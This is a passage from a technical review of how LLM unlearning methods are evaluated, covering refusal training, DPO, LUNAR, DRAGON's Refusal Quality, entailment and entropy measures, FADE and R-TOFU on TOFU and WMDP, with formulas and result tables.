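Here $u$ is the marked information, $q$ the question and $r$ the normal answer. On new questions about real authors from TOFU, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B replied "forgot" to 85 percent of the related questions and answered 80 percent of the unrelated ones correctly. Without fine-tuning, the model given five examples in its prompt replied "forgot" to 90 percent of the related questions but answered only 25 percent of the unrelated ones correctly, largely because it replied "forgot" to those too.

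By the standards of context awareness, "forgot" is about as uninformative as a refusal can be. But Takashiro and colleagues count any reply except "forgot" to a related question as a hallucination, which would include even a contextual refusal that named the subject. ICUL never produced "forgot", so their scores for it can't show how relevant its answers were.

Takashiro and colleagues examined the models with the logit lens, which decodes the internal state at each layer into the word the model would produce if processing stopped there. They asked where one would find the Eiffel Tower, once with "Paris" marked to be forgotten and once with "Japan" marked. "Paris" appeared inside the model in both cases. When "Paris" was marked, the model switched to "forgot" only in the final layer. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

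They also counted the layers in which the correct answer was the most likely word, but this evidence is harder to interpret. For Llama-2-7B with LoRA, the average score is between 0.03 and 0.34, depending on the dataset. Their formula adds up layers, so 0.34 would mean that the answer ranked first in about one layer for every three questions. If they divided by the number of layers without mentioning it, the answer would have ranked first in about a third of the layers. The knowledge is still detectable in either case, but in the first it is much fainter than the Eiffel Tower example suggests.

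Training only the last layer of Llama-2-7B gave a score of 0.00 throughout, which the researchers interpret as a more aggressive kind of forgetting. But training the last layer can't remove anything from the layers before it. It may instead have altered the final decoding step, which the logit lens uses to read every layer.

This is indirect evidence about DRAGON, since Takashiro and colleagues changed their models' weights. It suggests that a model can keep an answer available internally even after training to withhold it. DRAGON involves no such training, so the original model's stored knowledge is unchanged.

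NPO isn't a standard for removal either, even though it changes the weights. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-2 models unlearned part of TOFU and then trained on the forget set again. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO rapidly recovered the lost answers, as did a model trained to say "I don't know". Models retrained from scratch without the forget set resisted relearning the most. Thaker and colleagues argue on similar grounds that nobody has shown fine-tuning to be more reliable than prompts and filters at keeping forgotten data out of reach. They add that if the original weights are public, no later change to the model can take the data back.

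## Measuring refusals by their likeness to other refusals

If a model has to withhold something, many researchers would rather it openly decline than make something up. After a refusal, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a user who is given an invented date has no reason to doubt it. Shen and colleagues think developers must solve the problem of invented and incoherent answers before unlearning is fit for commercial use.

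This preference for refusals conflicts with the formal aim of unlearning, which is to match the retained model. On TOFU, the retained model mostly invents answers about the forgotten authors. A refusal can also reveal more than an invented answer. If a model refuses only questions about one author, anyone can guess that somebody wanted that author forgotten.

### Training on "I don't know"

The direct way to get refusals is to train on them. Experimenters pair each forget-set question with a reply from a list such as TOFU's and fine-tune the model on these pairs together with the retain set:

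$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both terms are the ordinary training loss. Unlike NPO's loss, this loss specifies what the model should answer instead. It makes the true answer less likely only indirectly, by making the refusal more likely. Wang and colleagues call this method preference optimization, although it doesn't compare two responses.

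Direct preference optimization (DPO) does compare them. It treats the refusal as the preferred response and the true answer $y_f$ as the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

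The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The loss depends only on the difference and falls as it grows. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the refusal becomes ten times less likely and the true answer becomes ten billion times less likely. The difference is then 0.1 × ln(10⁹), or 2.07, and $\sigma$ rises to 0.89. The loss has fallen even though the model has become less likely to give the refusal.

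DPO can therefore make both replies less likely, which may explain some strange outputs. When Shen and colleagues asked their DPO model what kind of books the invented author Jaime Vasquez writes, it replied, "They can't... they just can't write about that stuff."

In tests by Wang and colleagues on TOFU, DPO failed to remove half of the answers in the 1 percent set. On the larger sets, it damaged the model so badly that the knowledge retention ratio fell to 0, while training on "I don't know" replies kept the ratio at 0.57 and 0.64. The DPO formula they give has no retain term, which probably explains much of the damage.

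### Controllability and LUNAR

Both kinds of training teach the model fixed sentences. Shen and colleagues want refusals that fit the question, which they call controllability. They define an unlearned model as controllable if it can explicitly convey that it is unable to respond, in text that stays "dynamic, contextually aware, and coherent".

Their method, LUNAR, relies on the fact that chat models already decline some questions. It works like this:

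1. Collect reference prompts that the original model declines. These are either harmful requests or 200 questions that GPT-4 wrote about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries.
2. At a chosen layer $l$, average the model's internal activations over the reference prompts and over the forget set, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a^{(l)}(x)$$

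3. Train a single weight matrix in that layer so that its output shifts by $r^{(l)}$ on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set.

The later layers then receive input that resembles a question the model would decline. LUNAR applies the same shift to every forgotten question, so the differences between questions should remain. This may be why its refusals can still mention the subject of the question.

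To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues generate responses and compute two cosine similarities. One compares the responses with a desired refusal, such as an apology for not having access to the information, and the other compares them with refusals for the wrong reason, such as danger. They pick the layer with the largest difference between the two. They also considered using the probability that a response starts with "I", but this could lead to responses made up of repeated "I"s.

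Their measure of controllability, Refusal Quality, is also a cosine similarity. It compares the embedding of each response with those of a set of desirable refusals, such as "I don't have the specifics you're looking for". The table shows results for Llama2-7B on PISTOL, the dataset of fictitious contracts, and on TOFU. The replies respond to a question about the date of a contract between two firms, with dots in place of the firms' names. The true date is 06-02-1998.

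| Method | Reply about the contract | Refusal Quality, PISTOL | Refusal Quality, TOFU | Deviation Score, PISTOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained model | 05-09-2002 | 0.355 | 0.429 | 34.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 06-03-2007 | 0.353 | 0.456 | 52.4 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 06-02-1998 | 0.394 | 0.361 | 54.3 |
| NPO | 05-09-2019 | 0.352 | 0.509 | 39.8 |
| DPO | "I'm not sure what you're asking." | 0.524 | 0.515 | 22.8 |
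| LUNAR | "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract between …" | 0.677 | 0.608 | 7.8 |

LUNAR's reply is the best of these for a user. DPO's reply is worse than an ordinary "I don't know" because it suggests the question was unclear. The PISTOL scores match this impression. Methods that reply with a date score about 0.35, so that is roughly the bottom of the scale for this dataset.

On TOFU, however, NPO scores almost the same as DPO, although NPO's printed reply about Vasquez invents an answer about books of interviews on the Holocaust. With Gemma-7B on PISTOL, DPO scores 0.692 and LUNAR 0.701, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Refusal Quality can therefore fail to distinguish invented answers from refusals, and stock refusals from LUNAR's refusals.

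It also doesn't measure context awareness, which is part of the definition of controllability. None of the printed examples of desirable refusals mentions a subject, so a model that copied one of them would match it better than a model that named the contract.

LUNAR has an advantage in this comparison too. Shen and colleagues chose its layer using cosine similarity to a desired refusal, which is nearly the same as Refusal Quality. They tuned the other methods' learning rates on ROUGE scores, which don't reward refusals.

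The measure can still detect failures that word overlap misses. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues combined LUNAR with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, on Qwen2-7B. Word overlap was 0.075 on the forget set and 0.952 on the retain set, which gives an excellent Deviation Score of about 9. But Refusal Quality was only 0.160, less than half the score of a bare date. Unless that figure is a misprint, the model had stopped giving the true answers without learning to refuse.

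### DRAGON's Refusal Quality

Wang and colleagues use the same name for a different measure. They apply it to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

$$RQ = S + R + 0.2\,G$$

$S$ is the cosine similarity between a response and the closest refusal on TOFU's list. $R$ is the refusal rate according to a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on public collections of refusals and ordinary answers. $G$ comes from a gibberish detector, whose scores they rescale so that 0 is noise and 1 is clean text. The highest possible total is 2.2.

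The paper reports the components for one model, Yi-34B-Chat, on the biology questions. The comparison method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that hazardous text produces random activations at one layer.

| Model | Similarity to templates | Refusal rate | Text quality | Refusal Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.251 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.438 |
| RMU | 0.241 | 0.028 | 0.441 | 0.357 |
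| DRAGON | 0.330 | 0.174 | 0.884 | 0.681 |

For DRAGON, the sum is 0.330 + 0.174 + 0.2 × 0.884 = 0.681. The original model never refuses but gets almost two thirds of DRAGON's score, because any fluent English text has some similarity to the templates and passes the gibberish test. It also scores higher than RMU, which cuts accuracy on these questions from 74.9 to 30.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. By Refusal Quality alone, a model that gives out hazardous answers would rank above one that produces nonsense. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy, which corrects this.

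The components also show that DRAGON rarely refuses here. In the printed example, the model apologises and says it can't assist with the request, but the classifier counts only about one response in six as a refusal. The classifier may miss some refusals, although its F1 score on its own test data was 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues write that DRAGON has the highest Refusal Quality on WMDP, but on biology with the model Zephyr-7B, RMU scores 0.700 and DRAGON 0.599. Text quality can contribute at most 0.2, so at least 0.5 of RMU's score comes from similarity to refusals and the refusal rate, even though RMU doesn't train the model to refuse. The classifier was trained on ordinary answers and refusals, so it may be misclassifying broken text as refusals.

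The WMDP ablation, like the TOFU one, replaces DRAGON's question-specific instructions with fixed text. The scores below are for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, in that order.

| Version of DRAGON | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning instructions | 0.510, 0.454, 0.491 | 0.567, 0.532, 0.564 |
| Short template | 0.532, 0.501, 0.513 | 0.503, 0.588, 0.596 |
| Long template | 0.529, 0.468, 0.501 | 0.640, 0.583, 0.601 |
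| Full DRAGON | 0.599, 0.576, 0.544 | 0.921, 0.795, 0.875 |

Full DRAGON scores highest in every comparison. It beats the best fixed version by 0.21 to 0.28 on Llama, but only by 0.03 to 0.08 on Zephyr. The effect of the instructions evidently depends on how well the model follows them. Wang and colleagues don't split these scores into components, so a higher score could mean more refusals or refusals that are worded more like the templates.

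A higher score also doesn't mean that the refusals fit the question better. For hazardous questions, DRAGON's prompt includes a style guide for refusals. Under this guide, the model should give only a brief apology and a brief statement of inability, and should refer to the request only in abstract terms, such as "that request". This style produces refusals that would suit almost any question, though it may be sensible for questions about weapons.

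### Likeness to refusals and similarity to the question

The two measures that Wang and colleagues propose give conflicting results for stock refusals. Their idealized guardrail takes its refusals from the same TOFU list that Refusal Quality uses as templates, so each would have a similarity of 1. The classifier and the gibberish detector should also rate nearly all of them highly. The guardrail's Refusal Quality would therefore be close to 2.2, more than three times DRAGON's score on Yi-34B-Chat. Yet the same refusals have a consistency score of only 0.08 or 0.09, which Wang and colleagues treat as a serious loss of context.

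They report consistency only for TOFU, where they don't report Refusal Quality, so their results don't show the conflict. Computing both for the same responses should give roughly the following results, in which only the consistency score of template refusals is a measured value.

| Kind of response | Likeness to refusals | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Template refusal | Highest | Low (0.08 to 0.09) |
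| Contextual refusal | Fairly high | Middle to high |
| Invented answer in a full sentence | Low | Middle to high |
| Invented answer as a bare date | Low | Low |
| Gibberish | Low | Low |
| Refusal with the question pasted in | Fairly high | High |

The two measures can pick out contextual refusals only when used together. Likeness to other refusals separates them from invented sentences, and consistency separates them from stock refusals.

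This works only for individual responses, because a model that mixes stock refusals with invented sentences can have similar averages to a model that gives only contextual refusals.

Short answers are also a problem. "05-09-2019" is a relevant reply to a question about a date, but it shares no words with the question, so an encoder may place it as far from the question as gibberish. LUNAR's refusal, by contrast, reuses 12 of the question's 14 words and could score so far above the NPO-RT reference that the consistency gap would count against it.

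A system can also score well on both measures without understanding the question. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists "question-aware" refusal templates. One begins "Regrettably, I cannot answer" and then quotes the user's question in full. By the earlier calculation for parroting, such a reply would have a cosine of about 0.73 with both the question and the stock refusal.

Neither measure checks whether the reason given for a refusal is true. The reason in the refusal from LUNAR's model was that the model had no access to Vasquez's personal information or literary works. This may not be true, because the unlearning changed one matrix in one layer. Both measures would also give high scores to refusals of questions that the model should answer, so they need a comparison with the retain set.

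### Counting refusals

A simpler approach is to count refusals. *Unlearners Can Lie* does this for 1,200 WMDP questions under two prompts, one of which tells the model to refuse if it doesn't know or isn't confident. Comparing the two shows whether a model refuses without being told to. A program searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know", single words such as "sorry" or "unclear", and a "No" at the start of a sentence. This search can mistake an answer such as "The cause is unclear, but it is probably a virus" for a refusal, so the paper also checks the program against GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 responses from four unlearning methods.

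Refusals may also indicate that the model has lost the information. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that a good chat model declines when it has no answer, so a model that has forgotten something should decline too. If it gives a wrong answer instead, they suspect obfuscation, where training has added false facts without removing the true one. The true fact may then resurface when a question rules out the false ones.

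TOFU's retained models don't fit this argument, since they never learned the answers and still make them up. A likely explanation, from Shen and colleagues, is that models are often much worse at admitting ignorance after fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues use real people from Wikipedia and don't first fine-tune their models on facts about them.

Their own method, DF-MCQ, doesn't train on refusals at all. The model writes 20 passages about the person to be forgotten, and from these it generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training then makes the answer letters equally likely:

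$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c \mid X_i) \,\|\, \hat{P}(c \mid X_i)\big]$$

$P_\theta(c \mid X_i)$ is the model's probability for each letter $c$ given question $X_i$, and $\hat{P}$ gives every letter the same probability. A second term keeps the original probabilities for questions about 100 celebrities. Sun and colleagues compared DF-MCQ with NPO and with WHP+, which trains on passages about other people after replacing their names with the target's. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten people, two at a time.

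| Method | Refusal rate, open questions | ROUGE-L overlap with true answers | Accuracy, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0.53 | 74.3% |
| NPO | 0% | 0.35 | not tested |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 0.21 | 36.7% |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 0.11 | 18.9% |

After WHP+, the model said that the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City, but it still picked the right answer from five options nearly twice as often as guessing would (20 percent). After DF-MCQ, it replied that it couldn't find any information on Varchi. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 12.3 percent of the time after WHP+ and 88.2 percent of the time after DF-MCQ.

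The high refusal rate is partly due to tuning. Sun and colleagues asked the model for a passage about the target after every pass through the data and adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. DF-MCQ can produce refusals without any examples of them, but the experiment doesn't establish that forgetting alone leads to refusal.

The printed refusals are also only partly contextual. For a question about what position the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach held in Berlin, the model generated a reply that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name. This reply would fit any question about Wattenbach, but it would probably get a much higher consistency score than a stock refusal because it contains his name.

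High refusal rates don't rule out remaining knowledge either. Sun and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions and told the model it had to answer. After WHP+, it said yes to every question about the target, whether or not that was correct. After DF-MCQ, it said yes to 78 percent of the questions where that was correct and to 58 to 66 percent of the others. Sun and colleagues attribute such leanings to clues in the questions, such as a name that suggests a nationality. Some knowledge may also have survived, but the difference could be chance, because yes was the correct answer to only 23 questions.

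### Refusal training among twelve methods

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared refusal training with other approaches on a larger scale. They used twelve methods to remove WMDP's biology knowledge from Llama-3 8B Instruct. Five, including NPO, push the model's output away from the original. Four, including RMU, disrupt its internal representations. The other three, DPO, IDK+AP and ELM, aim for refusals. IDK+AP trains the model on "I don't know" replies, with an extra term to preserve normal answers. ELM trains it to respond as the original model would if prompted to act as a novice in the subject.

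The refusal methods looked worst on the usual multiple-choice test. This test takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, so a model cannot refuse. Fan and colleagues therefore also had the models write out their answers, and used a language inference model to measure how often a response implied the correct answer. The three refusal methods differed widely on this measure, and DPO did best. DPO also kept the model's ability to follow instructions and solve maths problems close to the original level, an advantage that doesn't show up on MMLU.

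IDK+AP did far more damage to the model's general abilities. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which raises the probability of refusals too aggressively. Starting with a few epochs of DPO reduced the damage. When they combined multiple-choice and written results, the methods that disrupt representations generally ranked highest, followed by the refusal methods and then the group that includes NPO.

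One of their examples shows why written answers matter. Asked about a risk of synthesising RNA viruses, the NPO and RMU models chose the same wrong option, which counts as successful forgetting. When they answered in writing, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model produced a grammatical fragment unrelated to viruses.

The written test still can't show whether a model refuses well, because nonsense, like a refusal, passes by not implying the correct answer. Fan and colleagues also included two worked examples in the prompts, with answers like "C. tiger", to keep responses within the given options. A model trained to decline may well follow the examples and pick an option instead.

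The refusal methods also differed in how well they resisted adversarial prompts designed to bring the knowledge back. IDK+AP resisted them almost completely and ELM almost not at all, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy.

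## Comparing outputs with the original model, the true answer and the retained model

Most researchers used to judge the text of unlearned models by ROUGE alone. Yuan and colleagues added token entropy to detect repetition, before-and-after similarity to detect drift from the original model's answers, and an entailment score to check factual accuracy.

### Three measures and what they catch

Token entropy measures how varied the words of a response are:

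$$\text{TE} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k \log_2 s_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, $m$ is the number of distinct tokens, and $s_k$ is the $k$-th distinct token's share of the response. A response with no repeated tokens scores 1, and one that repeats a single token scores 0. In the made-up gibberish "den den of of den running running of", "den" and "of" each make up 3/8 of the text and "running" makes up 2/8. The entropy is 1.56 out of a possible 3, so the score is 0.52.

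Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model asked about the Eiffel Tower after gradient ascent with retain training. It placed the tower in Paris and then kept repeating the word "work". The answer gets a perfect ROUGE recall of 1 because the reference answer is just "Paris", but token entropy detects the repetition.

Before-and-after similarity compares the response $r_i$ with the original model's response $r_i^0$ to the same question:

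$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(\cos(e(r_i^0), e(r_i)),\, 0\big)$$

The encoder $e$ is paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2. One printed example comes from a model unlearned with NPO-RT on TOFU's 5 percent forget set. When asked how many novels the invented author Yevgeny Grimkov has published, the model answered five instead of nine and added a list of titles, two of them twice. The response contains seven of the eight reference words, but the extra text moves its embedding away from that of the original answer.

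The entailment score uses a classifier trained on natural language inference, which decides whether one text follows from another. The score is the share of pairs where it does:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,a_i \Rightarrow b_i\,]$$

On the forget set, $a_i$ is the response and $b_i$ the true answer, so a response that contains the true answer counts as a leak even if other text surrounds it. On TOFU's retain set the order is reversed, so the response has to follow from the true answer and any invented addition fails. For example, a model unlearned with NPO-RT named the author born in Kuwait City as Fatima Al-Sabah. The classifier would label the pair a contradiction, although the rest of the sentence closely follows the question.

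The reversed order can pass an answer that leaves out the requested information. "Yevgeny Grimkov has published novels" would pass because it follows from the true answer, even though it doesn't give the number of novels. This may explain why NPO-KL's entailment score rose from 0.31 to 0.72 between the 1 and 10 percent splits, while its overlap with the true retain-set answers fell from 0.86 to 0.32.

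The classifier also handles meaningless strings badly, so Yuan and colleagues count any pair with a ROUGE score below 0.1 as not entailed. This prevents gibberish from being counted as entailed, but it could miss an output that leaks the information in entirely different words.

### Results for NPO and for refusal training

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU. All methods include some training on the retain set. Answer preservation is an extra term added to refusal training. Maximum-entropy training pushes the model towards giving every word in its vocabulary the same probability.

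| Method | Forget set | Token entropy, retain | Before-and-after, retain | Entailment, retain | Before-and-after, forget | Entailment, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO-RT | 1% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| NPO-RT | 10% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| "I don't know" training | 1% | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "I don't know" training | 10% | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
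| The same with answer preservation | 1% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| The same with answer preservation | 10% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 1% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| DPO | 10% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 10% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

On the larger set, DPO and plain refusal training made the model refuse most retain-set questions as well. The other two measures detect this, but token entropy doesn't, because a short refusal rarely repeats a word.

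The usual retain term keeps the true answer likely, but nothing in it stops a refusal from becoming likelier still. Answer preservation compares the two directly. For a retain-set question $x$ with true answer $y$ and a stock refusal $y'$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

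The loss falls as the refusal becomes less likely relative to the answer. With this term, the model kept answering retain-set questions much as before and still refused the forgotten ones.

NPO-RT leaks the true answer more often than the refusal methods do. On the 1 percent set, the true answer follows from more than a quarter of its responses. Yuan and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn 20 real people. On questions about other people, whom the model was supposed to remember, NPO-RT's answers scored 0.54 for overlap with the true answers but 0.13 for entailment. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to give relevant but incorrect answers.

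These results also suggest what kind of answers Wang and colleagues' reference model gave. The overlaps that Yuan and colleagues report for NPO-RT give Deviation Scores of 46.2, 60.2 and 62.5 on the three TOFU splits, while Wang and colleagues report 46.4, 69.9 and 64.7. Both teams used the same base model and learning rate, so their NPO-RT models probably behaved similarly.

If so, the reference model's answers tended to start on topic and then ramble. After NPO-RT on the 10 percent set, the answer to a question about Takashi Nakamura's books misspelled his name and included a real title, "The Breath Between Waves". The answer to a retain-set question about a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, said that no such renowned authors exist, then went on for several sentences about the genre's popularity in the United States.

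NPO-RT's output gets more repetitive as the forget set grows. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran NPO-RT at the same learning rate as Wang and colleagues and also measured token entropy on the forget set. Entropy, which is lower for more repetitive text, was 0.92, 0.70 and 0.54 on the three splits. Wang and colleagues' consistency scores for NPO-RT were 0.52, 0.52 and 0.55. Unless the two papers' models differed more than their Deviation Scores suggest, the consistency score did not reflect a severe rise in repetition.

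### Two different scores called CS

Papers abbreviate both before-and-after similarity and the consistency score as CS, and both are cosines between sentence embeddings. The consistency score compares the response with the question. Before-and-after similarity compares the responses given before and after unlearning and doesn't use the question, so it measures how much the response changed, regardless of whether either version was relevant.

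The desired values differ too. Yuan and colleagues want before-and-after similarity to be low on the forget set, because the original model gives the true answer there. A contextual refusal that names the author and mentions the parents' work would probably score worse than "I'm not sure", because it shares more with the original answer. Wang and colleagues, however, treat a stock refusal's low consistency score as a fault. The two measures are easy to confuse because stock refusals score about 0.08 on both.

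Gibberish also gets a low before-and-after similarity score. On the 10 percent set, refusal training with answer preservation scored 0.08 and maximum-entropy training scored 0.09. When asked about Nakamura's books, the refusal-trained model replied that it couldn't provide insights into the subject, while the maximum-entropy model printed the same Cyrillic letter hundreds of times.

Yuan and colleagues combine their forget-set results into one number, forget efficacy. It is 1 minus the average of five measures: ROUGE, the probability of the true answer, a version of the truth ratio, before-and-after similarity and the entailment score. The model that produced the row of Cyrillic letters has the best score, 0.95, while the model trained to refuse scores 0.74. Almost all of that gap comes from the two measures based on probabilities. After refusal training, the average probability of the words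 in the true answer was still 0.70, against 0.01 after maximum-entropy training. The lower score therefore reflects a real difference, since the refusing model still gives the true answer a high probability, but forget efficacy gives no credit for a reply that a user can read.

Maximum-entropy training is meant to have this effect. Yuan and colleagues want the model to respond to forgotten questions like a model with random weights, which can't leak anything or mislead anyone. But such responses are about the worst possible outcome by the standard of context awareness.

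### The retained model as a reference for relevance

The retained model shows how a model that never saw the forget set responds. NPO-RT can only approximate those responses. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that claims of unlearning need an explicit reference model, ideally one retrained without the forget set, or the strongest reasonable proxy where retraining is infeasible. Unlearning shouldn't suppress capabilities that the reference model has.

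If unlearning should preserve a model's ability to stay on topic, the natural comparison for a consistency score on TOFU is the retained model. Using NPO-RT as the reference makes its side effects part of the standard, because NPO-RT is itself an unlearning method.

Yuan and colleagues object to using the retained model as a target. Outside benchmarks, few people can afford to retrain a language model, and finding every passage about a person in a huge training corpus is hard. Even if a retained model were available, its free-form answers would be unpredictable. On TOFU, where the retained model exists, GPT-4o classified 74 percent of that model's forget-set answers as hallucinations. One answer described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father as a makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist, while in the true answer her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

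They see a legal risk in imitating this, because a person who has asked to be forgotten can't tell whether a direct but wrong answer comes from the unlearning or is an ordinary model error. They recommend that the model either generate nothing relevant or openly show ignorance.

This is a good argument against wanting invented answers, but a weaker one against using the retained model as a yardstick for relevance. The 74 percent even supports that use. GPT-4o was told to call an answer a hallucination only if it responded directly to the question and contradicted the reference, so in GPT-4o's judgement at least 74 percent of the retained model's answers addressed the question. The paper doesn't break down the remaining 26 percent, which could be lucky guesses, admissions of ignorance or irrelevant text. No comparable figure exists for Wang and colleagues' NPO-RT model.

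A developer who wants refusals could therefore still use the retained model's consistency score as a reference for how on-topic answers score with a given encoder. But a contextual refusal may be as relevant as an invented answer and still score lower or higher because of its wording, so a small gap from the retained model's score wouldn't be a fair target for refusals without human ratings to calibrate it.

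### Matching the retained model's whole distribution

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view from Yuan and colleagues. It argues that unlearning succeeds only if nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from the retained one, even by the answers they invent.

Cho and colleagues first show that a better score on TOFU's forget quality, the p-value of its truth-ratio test, does not guarantee that a model has forgotten. They report it as a logarithm, so 0 is the best value. After gradient ascent on the 1 percent set, a Llama-3.1-8B model's score improved from −20.7 to −5.0, but when asked about Al-Kuwaiti's parents, the model still repeated word for word that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. When they used the original answers in the test instead of paraphrases, the score dropped to −31.1.

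Yuan and colleagues found the same problem. After nine passes through the 1 percent set with NPO-RT, the p-value reached 0.92, where anything above 0.05 usually counts as success, but the true answer still followed from 27.5 percent of the responses.

The alternative that Cho and colleagues propose, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), uses no prepared answers. It works like this:

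1. Sample 100 responses to each forget-set question from the retained model and 100 from the unlearned model.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to every sampled response.
3. Average the differences between the log-probabilities in both directions and add the two averages.

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

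Here $c$ is the question, $x$ is a response, and $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the distributions of the retained and unlearned models. Identical models score 0. Two retained models trained with different random seeds also differ slightly, so the distance between them is the realistic target.

Cho and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU, including NPO and DPO, and none reached that target. NPO and DPO often levelled off far above it, and two methods based on gradient ascent moved further from it as training went on.

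One of their examples is a question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The table shows the probabilities that three retained models give to the same guesses from model A, converted from some of the printed log-probabilities assuming natural logarithms.

| Guess | Retained model A | Retained model B | Retained model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
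| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% |
| A dietitian | 3% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| A professional photographer | 2% | 1% | 3% |

After NPO, the probability of each of these guesses was below one in ten billion. The model instead produced text such as a passage that begins by explaining that a hairdresser's role is "not just about cutting". This passage is still about professions, but no longer about the father.

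Cho and colleagues conclude that retained models converge on similar answers. The table only partly supports this, because model A is over a thousand times as likely as model C to say "dietitian". But all three models give the same kind of answer, a short sentence that gives the father a profession. Yuan and colleagues are right that the content is hard to predict, but a reference for relevance only needs the kind of answer to be stable. It is less clear whether it would be stable outside TOFU, because the models may have learned to guess during fine-tuning.

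Cho and colleagues count refusals as failures, along with gibberish, because a model that lacked the knowledge would be unlikely to refuse. The DPO model's most likely response was "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", to which the retained model gives a probability of around $10^{-31}$. The DPO model's next two most likely responses name the father's true profession, civil engineer, so here too the correct answer still ranked high after refusal training.

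They also worry that unusual behaviour reveals the unlearning. In their tests with image generators, models made to forget Van Gogh's style produced pictures with no recognisable style when asked for a Van Gogh, while retained models produced a consistent but wrong style. An observer could therefore easily tell which model had undergone unlearning.

FADE indicates relevance only when the distance is small, because a model close to the retained one must be answering on topic. A large distance could come from either a helpful contextual refusal or endless repetition of the word "narratives". FADE also requires a retained model and access to both models' probabilities.

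### R-TOFU: relevant reasoning, forgotten answers

Later researchers have used Yuan and colleagues' measures but combined them differently. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) apply them to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They added reasoning texts to all 4,000 TOFU questions, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the result and then tried to make the model forget.

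For the final answers, they subtract ROUGE, before-and-after similarity and the entailment score from 1 and take the harmonic mean, which one low value pulls down sharply. The reasoning needs different treatment. If the model changes the order of its steps, ROUGE over the whole text drops although the content is still there. If it copies the opening sentence and then goes elsewhere, the cosine of the whole text stays high although the rest has changed. Yoon and colleagues therefore match each of the $m$ original steps $c_i$ with the most similar new step $\hat{c}_j$:

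$$\text{step-wise score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \, \text{sim}(c_i, \hat{c}_j)$$

They compute this with ROUGE and cosine similarity, add a GPT-4o rating of how much of the answer the reasoning still reveals, and combine the three in the same way. Higher scores mean more forgetting. They then compare three kinds of refusal training.

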